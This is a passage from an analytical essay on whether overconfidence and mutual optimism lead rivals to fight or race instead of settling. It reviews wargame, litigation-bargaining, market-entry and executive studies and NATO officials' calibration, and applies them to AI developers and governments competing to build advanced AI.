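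If rivals have different priors, one's confidence gives the other little reason to doubt its own chances. Suppose two laboratories have seen all of each other's results, but each still believes that its own approach to AI is better and puts its chance of winning at 70%. Each also knows what the other believes. When one sees the other preparing to race, it learns nothing new, because it already knew its rival was confident and attributed this to poor judgment. With linear utility, the two can't reach a deal unless the combined costs of racing are at least 40% of the prize.

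Two rivals' estimates of their own chances of winning can add up to more than one even if rivals are not optimistic on average. If their judgments simply varied, the estimates would add up to less than one about as often as to more. But rivals with low estimates would tend to settle, while those with high estimates would fight or race. Someone who studied only wars and races would then find optimists on both sides even if people had no bias towards optimism. To show such a bias, one would also have to study rivals who settled.

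### Telling secrets from bias

If two rivals disagree about who will win only because each has secrets, their estimates should converge once trusted inspectors tell each what the other has. If they still disagree widely after seeing the same evidence, either their priors differ or at least one is reasoning badly. Inspection would not solve a commitment problem unless it also made any agreement between them harder to break.

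Secrets become a less convincing explanation for both sides' confidence the longer they stay confident while watching each other. Japan could keep its advantages secret until it attacked, but AI developers compete for years and can often see one another's products and spending. A developer should treat a rival's continued investment as some evidence that the rival has good prospects. This is weaker evidence than Bob's willingness to bet, because the rival may be investing out of fear of falling behind or to look stronger than it is.

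## Laboratory experiments on conflict and bargaining

Private information and bias are hard to tell apart in real conflicts, but researchers can separate them in a laboratory by giving both sides the same information and recording what each expects before the contest begins. Sometimes they can also choose at random which participants to make more confident.

### A wargame over diamonds

*Overconfidence in Wargames* (Johnson, McDermott, Barrett and colleagues, 2006) describes a wargame that 200 people played in pairs. The two players in each pair led countries that claimed the same diamonds, and either could attack the other during the six rounds. Players estimated their rank among all 200 before and after the game. The earlier estimates are more useful here because players had not yet seen the result.

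The players' estimates of their own rank averaged 72.3, whereas accurate estimates would have averaged 100.5. Men ranked themselves 56.5 on average and women 93.9, so most of the overplacement came from the men.

These ranks translate roughly into chances of winning. Someone who expects to come 72nd expects to do better than about 64% of the other players. Two such players are mutually optimistic, since their estimated chances of beating each other add up to about 1.28, but with square-root utility they could still reach a deal. Two average men, each with an estimate of about 72%, would narrowly fail to reach a deal if fighting cost nothing.

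Players who attacked had ranked themselves higher than players who did not, but the evidence for this link is weak. If confidence and attacking were unrelated, a difference at least this large would still appear about one time in twenty (p = 0.049). The difference was not significant among men alone or among women alone, though this could be because smaller groups make a real difference harder to detect. Men also ranked themselves far higher than women did. If men were more likely to attack for some other reason, the whole sample would show a link even if confidence had no effect on attacking.

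Players who expected to rank higher tended to rank slightly lower, with a correlation of −0.16 between expected and actual rank. The relationship is weak, but it counts against the idea that confident players privately knew how good they were.

*Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) cites the wargame as evidence that overconfidence causes war. The evidence is weak because the experimenters did not manipulate players' confidence. Aggressive people might both attack more and rate themselves more highly, and players who already planned to attack might have convinced themselves they would succeed. Others may have attacked because they feared being attacked, much as fear of falling behind could drive the players in the idealised AI race experiment.

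### One case file, two predictions

A series of bargaining experiments comes closer to showing that disagreement about an outcome prevents a deal. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes the case they share, in which a motorcyclist is suing a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. One student plays the plaintiff and another the defendant, and both read the same 27 pages of evidence from a real Texas lawsuit. They have 30 minutes to settle. If they fail, the plaintiff gets the $30,560 that a judge awarded after reading the same material. The students do not know this amount while they bargain.

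Before bargaining, each student predicted the judge's award and earned a small reward for coming close. Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, points out that the students knew their opponents would not see these predictions, so they had no reason to bluff. In the early experiments, plaintiffs still predicted awards almost twice as large as those defendants predicted.

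Pairs with a larger gap between their two predictions were less likely to settle. In the 1997 experiment, the gap averaged $6,562 in the 39 pairs that settled and $41,800 in the 10 that did not. Some pairs had first listed the weaknesses in their own case, which made settlement more common. Among the 26 pairs that had not, the gap averaged $21,783, and nine pairs failed to settle.

The fees help explain why such gaps matter. Each side paid $5,000 for every five-minute round that ended without a deal, so a pair that never settled paid $25,000 each, or $50,000 together (Autor 2006, lecture slides *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*). If two students cared only about their average payoff and their predictions were $41,800 apart, both could expect to gain from settling at the start. But after one failed round, a deal could save them only $40,000 together, and no settlement would look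 better to both of them than the judge's ruling. A pair with a gap of $21,783 would reach the same point after three failed rounds. Rivals in a race face a similar problem, because money they have already spent is no longer a reason to settle.

The link between the gap and impasse could still have another cause. For instance, a stubborn person might both predict a favourable ruling and refuse to compromise. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues, 1995) addressed this by varying when students learned their roles. Some learned them before reading the file, and others only after they had read it and made their predictions, just before bargaining. Stubborn people should be about equally common in both groups.

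Students who knew their role while reading made more biased predictions, and Landeo reports that their pairs took longer to settle and failed to settle more often. They also disagreed more about how much weight a judge would give to 16 arguments from the case. Autor notes that once the analysis controlled for these differences in perception, it no longer seemed to matter when students learned their role. The students apparently read the evidence in their own side's favour, and the resulting disagreement kept them from settling.

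This experiment is better evidence than the wargame because both students had the same file and knew they did, so Fearon's explanation from private information cannot account for their different predictions. Under the common prior assumption, they should have reached the same prediction.

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and found weaker evidence for the result. Pairs again settled less often when they knew their roles from the start, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication successful, which seems generous, although they also found that the one-sided weighing of arguments could account for all of the effect they observed.

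It is also unclear whether the students refused to settle because of what they expected or because of what they thought they deserved, because knowing their role biased both their prediction of the award and their opinion of a fair settlement. In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) ran a simulated labour dispute in which strikes lasted longer when the two sides' ideas of fairness were more biased. A government that feels entitled to most of the gains from AI might likewise refuse an equal split even if it judged its chance of winning accurately.

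### Raising confidence with an easy quiz

In *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?*, Colzani and Santos-Pinto (2021) changed people's confidence directly by randomly giving 190 participants, mostly students, an easy or a hard general knowledge quiz with 46 questions. This relies on Moore and Healy's finding that easy tasks encourage overplacement and hard tasks encourage underplacement. Participants estimated their own rank and their partner's in a group of 24. Relative to their partners, those who took the easy quiz placed themselves about two ranks too high, and those who took the hard quiz placed themselves about two ranks too low.

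Each pair then had ten minutes to divide a sum of money and got nothing if they failed to agree. Pairs that had done well on the quiz for their group divided 39 Swiss francs, and the others divided 20.

| Quiz | Sum to divide | Pairs | Pairs that failed to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 francs | 25 | 7 (28%) |
| Easy | 39 francs | 22 | 0 |
| Hard | 20 francs | 20 | 1 (5%) |
| Hard | 39 francs | 28 | 1 (4%) |

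Altogether, 15% of pairs failed to agree after the easy quiz and 4% after the hard one. These percentages represent only seven failures and two, respectively. The difference has a p-value of 0.076 even on a one-sided test, which checks only for an effect in the predicted direction.

The students were not predicting the outcome of a contest, either. A failed negotiation paid both of them nothing however confident they were, so every division of the money was within the bargaining range. They also learned before bargaining which of them had done better on the quiz. Overconfidence seems instead to have made them feel entitled to more of the money. When Colzani and Santos-Pinto asked both partners what share they could fairly keep, the two answers added up to 116% of the money after the easy quiz and 108% after the hard one. Part of the difference between the quizzes may not be due to overconfidence,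 since people who had answered 31 questions correctly might feel they had earned more than people who had answered eight.

All the overconfident pairs with the larger sum reached an agreement, and just over half of them split it equally. This resembles Drexler's argument that abundance makes sharing easier. But the experimenters gave the larger sum to pairs with better scores instead of assigning it at random, and those pairs may have differed in other ways. The size of the sum also made almost no difference after the hard quiz.

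The hard-quiz result is also evidence against the hypothesis that overconfidence makes rivals race. Pairs who took the hard quiz almost always reached a deal, and AI developers may have more in common with them than with those who took the easy quiz.

### Why a costly bias might persist

An economist might object that this bias should not last, because people who overrate their chances lose money. They should either learn from their losses or be replaced by competitors with better judgment.

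Learning may be slow, though. Babcock and colleagues argue that a litigant would have to lose at trial many times to discover the bias, and could blame each loss on an unfair judge. Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2025) describes research that compared lawyers' confidence before trial with their results. The lawyers were overconfident, and years of experience did not measurably improve their predictions.

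Overconfidence also has benefits that may offset its costs. In *The Role of Self-Confidence in Teamwork*, Bruhin, Petros and Santos-Pinto (2024) used easy and hard quizzes to change the confidence of people working in teams. Overconfident people worked harder and left less of the work to their teammates, and their teams earned more. Overconfidence can also help a person who receives an offer in bargaining. In a model by Farmer and Pecorino that Landeo reviews, the bias acts as a commitment device, because someone who sincerely expects to win in court will turn down a low offer, which gives the other side a reason to offer more. However, the bias also makes impasse more likely.

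### A simulated world of overconfident states

Johnson and colleagues built a simulation to test whether overconfidence could benefit states in war. Fifty states share a grid of 900 provinces. In each turn, a state collects one unit of resources from every province it holds and estimates its chance of beating each neighbour. It attacks the neighbour with the highest estimate, if that estimate is above 50%. The side that commits more resources usually wins and takes a province from the loser. A state at war with several neighbours has to divide its resources among those wars.

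Each state multiplies its own resources by a confidence factor, α, when deciding whether to attack. A state with a factor of 2 believes it is twice as strong as it is, and a state with a factor of 1 judges its strength accurately. Only real resources affect who wins. States also see their neighbours' true strength, so an overconfident state cannot frighten others into giving way.

Overconfident states came to dominate, even though they started extra wars against opponents stronger than themselves. Most runs ended with one state holding the entire grid. The typical surviving state was overconfident under every combination of grid size, number of states and other settings that Johnson and colleagues tested. Moderately overconfident states did best, and those with extremely high overconfidence factors did poorly.

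Part of the reason is that overconfident states fight more often. Many are destroyed, but a few win several wars in a row, and each conquest gives them more resources for the next. Overconfident states also tend to attack a weak neighbour at the same time as other states, which forces the victim to split its defences.

The results also depend on how likely victory must seem before a state attacks. If every state requires a 70% chance of winning, states that judge their odds accurately pass up wars they would probably win, while overconfident states fight them. If states will attack at worse than even odds, underconfident states do better because they avoid wars they would probably lose.

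The winner of a war loses nothing in the basic simulation. When Johnson and colleagues made fighting impose losses on both sides, the advantage of overconfidence shrank as those losses grew, and overconfident states dominated only while the losses were fairly small. They do not claim that overconfidence still benefits states, and they suggest that modern wars may have become too damaging for it to do so. A race that risked a catastrophe for everyone would likewise expose the winner to losses.

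A more basic limitation of the simulation as an answer to the economist's objection is that its states cannot negotiate, so they never have the option of a guaranteed share. The simulation shows that overconfident fighters can outcompete accurate ones, but not that they would do better than states that settled. States also cannot form defensive alliances, and Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that these could protect the weak and reduce the advantage of overconfidence.

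Overconfidence can also spread in this way even if it ruins most of the states that have it. The state that conquers the grid may be overconfident, but many of the states that disappeared were overconfident too. An actor with concave utility would not choose to be overconfident with such a high chance of ruin.

The simulation also does not show that false beliefs themselves cause success. A state with a factor of 2 is willing to attack a neighbour with up to twice its own resources. A state that judged the odds accurately but was willing to accept such poor ones would make the same choices and get the same results. Johnson and colleagues recognise that selection might favour risk-taking or aggression instead. They argue that overconfidence is a better way to produce the same behaviour, because it takes the odds into account and needs only a simple rule, but they did not run the alternatives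 against each other.

### What ten-dollar disputes can show

The stakes in all these bargaining experiments were tiny. In the 1995 experiment, each $10,000 in the lawsuit was worth $1 to the students, so they were arguing over $10. A randomised comparison is still valid with small stakes, because both groups face the same ones, but it can show only a limited amount about larger stakes. Landeo calls the evidence on whether higher payments change behaviour inconclusive.

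Small stakes matter even more for the question of racing. Ten dollars makes almost no difference to a person's wealth, so utility over the prize should be close to linear, and the break-even probability is much lower than it could be with the gains from advanced AI at stake. These experiments suggest that optimism can block a deal when there is little risk aversion to overcome, but they cannot show that it would do so when risk aversion is strong.

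Student samples are less of a problem because professionals show similar biases. Stark and Milyavsky report that earlier research found overconfidence among practising lawyers as well as law students when they represented one side of a case. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes a biased sense of fairness among negotiators for teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Autor cautions that the negotiators may have been speaking strategically, and that some other factor could explain the results.

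Disputes over real money also provide evidence. Colzani and Santos-Pinto cite a study of American civil lawsuits and another of salary arbitration in Major League Baseball, and the results of both fit optimism better than private information. Researchers did not control what the parties knew in these disputes, so they had to infer optimism from the pattern of settlements and outcomes.

Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla (2021), in *Negotiation Impasses*, reviewed the tasks used to study failed negotiations and concluded that they push people towards a deal, so real rivals might fail to agree more often than students do. The students also decided for themselves in half an hour or less, while a government deciding whether to race has months to consult advisers, who might correct its estimate of its chance of winning or raise it further.

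## Optimism among competing firms and technology developers

Unlike the students in the bargaining experiments, who had to divide something, a company must first decide whether to enter a contest or keep its money. Many companies seem to enter too readily, since most new businesses close within a few years. If founders enter because they overrate their own skill, AI developers might race for the same reason.

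### Betting on skill or on luck

The economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tested this explanation with a game in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999). In each round, 12 to 16 players had $10 each and decided at the same time whether to keep it or enter a market. The market had room for two, four, six or eight successful entrants, and everyone knew the number. Successful entrants shared $50 according to their rank, and all other entrants lost their $10. With room for two, the top entrant earned $33 and the second $17.

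Chance determined the players' ranks in half the rounds, and skill at puzzles or trivia determined them in the rest. The experimenters tested that skill only after the players had made all their decisions. Keeping the $10 resembles taking a guaranteed share, and entering resembles racing. Because the same people played both kinds of round, a general taste for gambling should have affected both equally.

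The entrants together made an average profit of $16.87 per round when chance set the ranks and lost an average of $1.56 when skill did. Each entrant beyond the market's capacity reduces their total profit by $10, so the difference amounts to nearly two extra entrants per round.

The players were aware of their competitors, since they also predicted how many people would enter and were mostly accurate. Many entered even though they expected the average entrant to lose money, so they must have thought they would do better than average.

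Average profit fell most in groups whose members had volunteered knowing that their pay would depend on sports and current events trivia, from $13.96 in the chance condition to −$13.13 in the skill condition. In the other groups, it fell from $19.79 to $10.83. Camerer and Lovallo attribute this to reference group neglect, or forgetting that the rivals who chose to compete also think themselves skilled. A trivia enthusiast may know more than most people but have no advantage against other enthusiasts. Similarly, an AI company may have better researchers than almost any other software company and still be average among the few companies trying to build the most powerful systems.

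### Two failed replications

Six of Camerer and Lovallo's eight sessions included only men. Danková and Servátka (2019), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, repeated the game with equal numbers of men and women. Their first experiment, with 118 participants in New Zealand, followed the original closely. Their second, with 112 participants in the Czech Republic, ranked people by how well they added numbers, a task at which men and women do about equally well.

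| Experiment | Average profit, ranks set by chance | Average profit, ranks set by skill |
|---|---|---|
| Camerer and Lovallo | $16.87 | −$1.56 |
| New Zealand | $29.27 | $26.15 |
| Czech Republic | 235 crowns | 207 crowns |

The Czech payoffs were nominally ten times the original ones, so the difference of 28 crowns is comparable to $2.80. Both differences are in the direction Camerer and Lovallo's explanation predicts, but each is only about a third of an extra entrant per round, and neither is statistically significant (p = 0.19 for both). Telling volunteers in advance that skill would matter did not significantly increase the effect of skill in either experiment.

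In New Zealand, women who knew in advance that trivia would affect their pay entered 27% of the time, compared with 43% for women who received a general invitation. The better-informed women also scored lower on the quiz than the men in their sessions, so their caution was reasonable. This difference disappeared in the Czech experiment.

The presence of women does not fully explain why the replications failed. If men were overconfident and women were not, the men in the new experiments should still have entered more often when skill determined the ranks, but skill had no clearer effect on men than on women. Danková and Servátka point to other possible causes. They ran their experiments in different countries about two decades later, and may have recruited participants differently. Two of the original sessions also used MBA students, while all the new participants were undergraduates. A result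 that disappears under these changes is weak evidence about how AI companies behave.

### Excess entry without overconfidence

Even a strong tendency to enter too often would not prove that people are overconfident, because Hogarth and Karelaia show in *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure* that imperfect judgment is enough to cause it. Some people overrate their skill, start a business and fail. Others underrate their skill and never start one, but nobody counts the businesses they would have run successfully.

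In one simulation, only the most skilled 16% of potential founders can succeed, and people's estimates of their own skill are only moderately accurate. Even when potential founders heavily underrate themselves on average, about 22% of those who enter fail. Most entrants also overrate their skill, because people who overestimate themselves are more likely to enter. As with wars, looking only at those who chose to compete can make an unbiased population seem overconfident.

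Hogarth and Karelaia also object to Camerer and Lovallo's comparison of chance and skill. In a market with room for only a few winners, people who know they are good at trivia have a good reason to expect to win if skill sets the ranks, but nobody does if chance sets them. More of these people may therefore enter when ranks depend on skill, even without any bias.

This objection explains extra entry better than it explains losses. Entrants who cared only about money and whose expectations were right on average would not lose money on average, for much the same reason that Fey and Ramsay's rational rivals would not both choose war. Camerer and Lovallo's trivia volunteers lost about $13 per round in total when skill determined their ranks, so either they overrated their chances or they got something other than money from competing.

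People may simply like to bet on themselves. Grieco and Hogarth (2004), in *Excess entry, ambiguity seeking, and competence*, gave students a quiz and then six choices between a gamble with even odds and a gamble with unknown odds. For one group, the chance of winning the second gamble depended on how their quiz scores ranked against those of the others. These students chose it 47% of the time. A control group, whose unknown odds did not depend on skill, chose it 33% of the time.

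Students who took a hard version of the quiz overestimated their scores, and those who took an easy version underestimated theirs, but the two groups were about equally willing to bet on themselves. Grieco and Hogarth conclude that feeling competent makes people bet on themselves and that overconfidence plays no part. That conclusion is too strong, because they compared the bets with students' errors about their scores, while the chance of winning depended on rank. A student could overestimate their score and still judge their rank correctly.

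If companies race partly because they enjoy testing their skill, better estimates of their chances might not stop them. They would also value a guaranteed share less than its size suggests, because accepting it would mean giving up the contest.

### Easy contests and hard ones

Moore and Healy found with their quizzes that people tend to overestimate how they rank against others on easy tasks and underestimate it on hard ones. *Overconfidence* describes an experiment by Moore, Oesch and Zietsma (2007) in which this pattern affected market entry, with too many people entering when the industry looked easy and too few when it looked hard.

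*Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry* (Cain, Moore and Haran, 2013) studied which kind of overconfidence leads people to enter markets. The researchers gave 160 people an easy quiz and a hard quiz, then asked them to choose which one to compete on. One competition had a $45 prize and the other $90. People who scored higher than their competitors got more tickets in a lottery for the prize.

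Two-thirds chose the easy quiz, and it made little difference whether that quiz carried the larger prize (70%) or the smaller one (64%). Because of the crowding, people who competed on the easy quiz could expect to win $2.52 on average, compared with $5.09 for those who competed on the hard one. Those who chose the easy quiz did so even though they expected it to be more crowded.

Overplacement predicted these choices better than overestimation did. People underestimated their own scores on the easy quiz, but they underestimated other people's scores by more, so they thought they had an advantage. Repeated experience may not correct this error. Moore and Cain (2007) gave participants 12 rounds with full feedback in an earlier study, *Overconfidence and underconfidence*, and too many still entered the easy contests.

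A second experiment by Cain and colleagues let people take a 10% chance of $15 instead of entering either competition. Only 15% did so, while 64% competed on the easy quiz and 21% on the hard one. Half the participants had to estimate everyone else's scores before choosing, but this barely affected their choices. Participants seem to have misjudged their competitors rather than forgotten about them.

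Cain and colleagues also asked 277 people at an American university how well they understood what it takes to succeed in various industries, and compared their answers with business records. Industries that people found easier to understand attracted more new firms relative to their size. The correlation remained after controlling for perceived barriers to entry, such as the need for a lot of capital. But the causation could be reversed, since people may think an industry is easy because many firms enter it.

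### What this predicts for AI developers

Building the most capable AI systems is very hard, so these results suggest that too few companies would try and that most would underrate their chances. But the developers who are racing chose to enter, so they are more like the minority who picked the hard quiz.

That minority was confident but not clearly overconfident. In the second experiment, the people who competed on the hard quiz answered 2.30 questions correctly on average, compared with 1.86 for all participants. They thought they had answered 5.32 correctly and that the average was 5.08. They greatly overestimated their scores but slightly underestimated their lead over the average, which they believed was 0.24 questions when it was actually 0.44.

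People who chose the same quiz had no advantage over one another on average. Any of them who assumed that their competitors were typical participants would have overrated their own chance of winning. Cain and colleagues did not ask people how they thought they ranked among those who chose the same quiz, so the experiment doesn't show whether they made this mistake. Self-selection can explain why AI developers are more confident than other people, but to be too confident of beating one another, they would also have to neglect or misjudge their reference group, the other developers.

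Reference group neglect may be less likely when rivals are few and well known. Cain and colleagues expect people to misjudge how they rank more when they compare themselves with a vague group than with a particular person. Moore and Small (2007) found that such errors shrink when people get accurate information about others' performance. A leading AI developer can name its main rivals and test many of their products, though it can't see their unreleased work.

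Past success could make developers overconfident even though their work is hard. According to Moore and Healy, people who do better than they expected raise their opinion of themselves more than their opinion of others. A laboratory whose models improve faster than it expected may do the same. It knows its own progress in detail but may not realise that its rivals have made just as much.

The students in Grieco and Hogarth's experiment reacted to success in much this way. After making their first six choices, they learned how many questions they had answered correctly, but not how anyone else had done. Students who had taken the easy quiz, and had underestimated their scores, then bet on themselves more often, in an average of 3.78 of six choices, up from 2.63. Among students who had taken the hard quiz, the average fell from 3.16 to 1.72. Their scores alone did not show their rank, which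 determined their chance of winning. An AI developer might likewise treat an impressive result as evidence that it is ahead, even if the whole field is advancing.

Quizzes also have a clear measure of success, while a developer can choose among many. Grieco and Hogarth give the example of someone starting a consulting business, who could compare themselves with all consulting firms, those in the same region or those with the same speciality. Two AI developers could each conclude that they are ahead by choosing the comparison that favours them. If one has the most capable model and the other has more computing power, both could be right about their own advantage and still too confident of winning.

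The hard-easy effect therefore weakens the case that AI developers overrate their chances, but it does not show that they underrate them. We also can't infer the answer from developers' experience, because the earlier studies that Danková and Servátka review have conflicting findings on whether experience makes people more or less overconfident.

### What founders say about their chances

In surveys, real business owners are much more confident than the quiz results would predict for a difficult task. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), in *Entrepreneurs’ Perceived Chances for Success*, surveyed 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners. Of these, 81% put their chance of success at 70% or more, and a third said they were certain to succeed. Only 39% gave businesses like theirs a chance of 70% or more. On average, they estimated an 81% chance for their own business and 59% for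 similar ones.

About two-thirds of the owners thought their chances were better than those of similar businesses, and only 5% thought their chances were worse. Owners with poorer prospects, based on their education, experience and finances, were about as optimistic as those who were well prepared. If the optimists had known something that justified their confidence, the better-prepared owners should have been noticeably more confident.

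How much the surveyed owners overrated their chances depends on what counts as success. Cooper and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 50% to 71% of businesses closed or changed hands within five years. The owners' average estimate of 81% looks far too optimistic by that measure, which counts the sale of a thriving business as a failure. Hogarth and Karelaia cite later research in which about half of businesses closed within four years, but the owners considered only about two-thirds of those closures unsuccessful. That implies a success rate of about 67%, so the surveyed owners were too optimistic by about 14 percentage points. With square-root utility, an error of that size would not make an evenly matched actor reject an equal split.

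The survey also questioned owners after they had started their businesses, typically a year earlier. Cooper and colleagues warn that people tend to exaggerate the merits of an option once they have chosen it, so starting a business may have made some owners confident. The survey left out everyone who had considered starting a business and decided against it. Owners also did not have to back their answers with money, and Hogarth and Karelaia cite an experiment by Hoelzl and Rustichini (2005) which suggests that people overplace themselves less when they do.

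These owners were also not competing for a single prize. Two shops in different towns can both succeed, so their owners' estimates of their own chances can add up to more than 100% without either being wrong. The survey shows that people who commit to a venture tend to rate its chances above those of similar ventures. This tendency would matter much more in a race that only one of them could win.

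### Confident chief executives and risky research

*CEO Overconfidence and Innovation* (Galasso and Simcoe, 2010) links executives' apparent confidence to what their firms do, using data on 627 chief executives at 290 large American firms between 1980 and 1994. It infers confidence from stock options, which let an executive buy company shares at a fixed price. Much of an executive's wealth and career already depends on the company, so a cautious executive would normally cash in very profitable options when allowed to. The study classified those who kept them as overconfident.

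After an overconfident executive took over, the number of patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, rose by 25% to 35%. Research spending rose by about 15%, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *Overconfident CEOs boost innovation, study says*. Patenting showed no unusual trend before the change, which makes it less likely that the firms were already becoming more innovative when they hired confident people.

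The effect was larger in more competitive industries. Galasso and Simcoe explain this with a model in which executives take on risky projects to prove their ability. Success is more impressive when competition is strong, and overconfident executives underestimate the chance of failure, so strong competition makes risky projects more attractive to them than to other executives. If the same is true of AI, able rivals might encourage an overconfident developer to race harder.

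Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh (2012), in *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?*, measured executives' confidence by their stock options and press descriptions. Firms with confident executives invested more in innovation and obtained more patents, but were more innovative only in industries where innovation was already important. Kraft, Dickler and Withers (2023), in *When do firms benefit from overconfident CEOs*, found the strongest link between overconfidence and breakthrough innovations at firms whose boards had both expertise and power.

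Confidence is hard to separate from tolerance of risk in these studies. An executive might keep stock options because they overrate the company's future or because they don't mind the risk of a fall in the share price. Either kind of executive would probably approve more risky research. The difference matters for explaining a race, because an executive who tolerates risk might race even with accurate beliefs. Some executives may also have known about promising research that outside investors did not, in which case their confidence was justified.

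The studies of risky research also can't show whether confidence would have led executives to turn down an agreement, because none of the executives had an offer from their competitors to share the profits of an invention.

### Lottery-like prizes and other people's money

Founders might also enter contests they expect to lose if the prize is large enough. Suppose a venture has a one-in-ten chance of returning 20 times the money invested. On average it returns twice the investment, even though nine out of ten such ventures fail. A high failure rate therefore doesn't prove that founders are overconfident.

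But a large prize is not enough to persuade a risk-averse founder to stake everything. With square-root utility, a one-in-ten chance of having 20 times as much money, and otherwise nothing, has less than half the utility of keeping the original money. Cooper and colleagues reject the comparison with lottery tickets for the owners they surveyed. Half had invested at least $20,000, and the typical owner worked 60 hours a week or more. Hogarth and Karelaia report that studies generally find founders no fonder of risk than other people.

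The explanation works better when investors bear the loss. An investor who puts a little money into each of many such ventures can expect a few successes to pay for the failures, so even a risk-averse investor might want each company to act as though it were risk-neutral. Galasso and Simcoe note that shareholders can bear risk more easily than chief executives, which may help explain why companies hire overconfident executives.

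Investors can also make racing less risky for a founder. If a founder would still get a quarter of the prize after losing, through salary and share sales, the break-even probability of winning under square-root utility falls from 71% to 41%, so a founder with an even chance of winning would race without being overconfident.

Companies whose utility is close to linear need only slight overconfidence to race, which weakens the argument that companies must be badly overconfident to do so. However, investors can't avoid every loss by spreading their money across companies, since a catastrophe caused by one developer could ruin all the companies.

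## How well national security officials judge uncertainty

If governments race to build advanced AI, the people estimating their chances of winning will include military officers, diplomats and intelligence analysts. They judge uncertainty for a living, so they might do it better than students or new business owners. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports that realist scholars typically expect officials to judge uncertainty without bias, because so much depends on getting it right. Others, it says, expect officials to be underconfident, because their profession discourages them from taking risks with their judgments.

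### How to score a probability

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and results. If a well-calibrated general gives many plans a 70% chance of success, about 70% of them should succeed. One failed plan can't show that the general judged badly.

A calibration curve plots stated probability along the bottom and the share of statements that proved true up the side. Perfect calibration gives a straight diagonal line. An overconfident person's curve is flatter, because things they call very likely happen less often than they say, and things they call very unlikely happen more often.

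Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. If half the statements in a quiz are true, someone who answers "50%" every time is perfectly calibrated, though their answers don't distinguish true statements from false ones. Researchers therefore also use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, counted as 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. An answer of 90% scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false. Lower scores are better, and an answer of 50% always scores 0.25.

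Suppose an official answers 90% to 100 statements, and 57 of them are true. The average score is

0.57 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.81 ≈ 0.35,

which is worse than the 0.25 the official would have earned by admitting complete ignorance. Answering 57% each time would have scored slightly under 0.25.

### What the officials got wrong

The figure of 57 comes from Friedman's survey of 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They were attending the US National War College, the NATO Defense College and similar institutions in Canada and Norway, where officers normally study once they reach the rank of colonel. About a quarter were civilians. Between 2015 and 2023, nineteen cohorts made 63,130 judgments. Each participant estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. More than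 90% of the officials in most cohorts took part, so the results don't come only from those who were keen to participate.

Every cohort of officials was overconfident. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Even when they were completely certain that a statement was true or false, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

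The mean Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of participants did worse than 0.250, so most would have improved their scores by answering 50% to everything. They did know something about the subjects, since the statements they considered more likely were in fact true more often. But they were so overconfident that this knowledge did them no good. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer. (Two minutes of reading about earlier cohorts' mistakes made later participants more accurate.)

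The results don't seem to depend on asking for percentages, which officials rarely use at work. When some participants instead answered in the standard phrases of American intelligence reports, the statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time. Officials were also at least as overconfident about future events as about present facts, although the questions about the future may have been harder.

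The officials' profession gave them no obvious advantage either. When 775 people recruited online took one of the same surveys, they were about as overconfident as the officials. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, did much better. Events they considered 80% likely happened 75% of the time, compared with 55% for the officials, but the volunteers were answering different questions, so this comparison is looser. In Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials*, Friedman says that students and financial professionals performed similarly to the officials in comparable surveys.

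### A tendency to say yes

The officials made larger errors about statements they thought were true. Their 90% judgments were 33 percentage points too high, while their 10% judgments were 22 points too low. They seemed especially prone to false positives (believing things that were false), but this could have resulted from how Friedman happened to word the statements.

To find out, he reversed the wording for some participants. Half estimated the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. Only one of these can be true, so the two groups' average answers should add up to about 100%. Across 280 questions, they added up to 110% on average, and to more than 100% on 244 of them. Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than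 how it could be false, or that they tend to agree with what they are asked.

Friedman connects this to mutual optimism, because at least one of two optimistic rivals must be overestimating its chance of a good outcome. If American officials ask whether America will win an AI race and Chinese officials ask whether China will, both may lean towards yes.

An excess of ten percentage points would rarely be enough to cause a race, though. Two evenly matched rivals would each put their chance of winning at 55%. With linear utility, that would rule out a deal only if their combined cost of racing were less than a tenth of the prize. With square-root utility, each would accept about 30% of the prize instead of racing, so a deal would still be possible.

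The same tendency could also make officials too pessimistic. If a leader asks whether the rival will win, the advisers may lean towards yes too. Friedman suggests that the bias may contribute to exaggerated fears of foreign threats. The bias's effect on a race may therefore depend on which question the leader asks.

The survey mainly measures overprecision about facts and events, not whether officials overrate their own country's chance of victory. If officials made the same errors when judging that chance, they could push a government toward either racing or settling. Under square-root utility, racing is better than an equal split only if the chance of winning is above 71%. An official who put the chance at 80% when the evidence supported 55% would therefore turn down the split. An official who put it at 10% when the evidence supported 32% would accept 1% of the prize instead of holding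 out for 10%.

The survey also included no officials from China, and Friedman says it is impossible to know whether the findings apply there. Mutual optimism depends on what both sides believe, so even a survey that asked NATO officials directly about their chances of winning could measure only one side's beliefs.

### Canadian analysts who were too cautious

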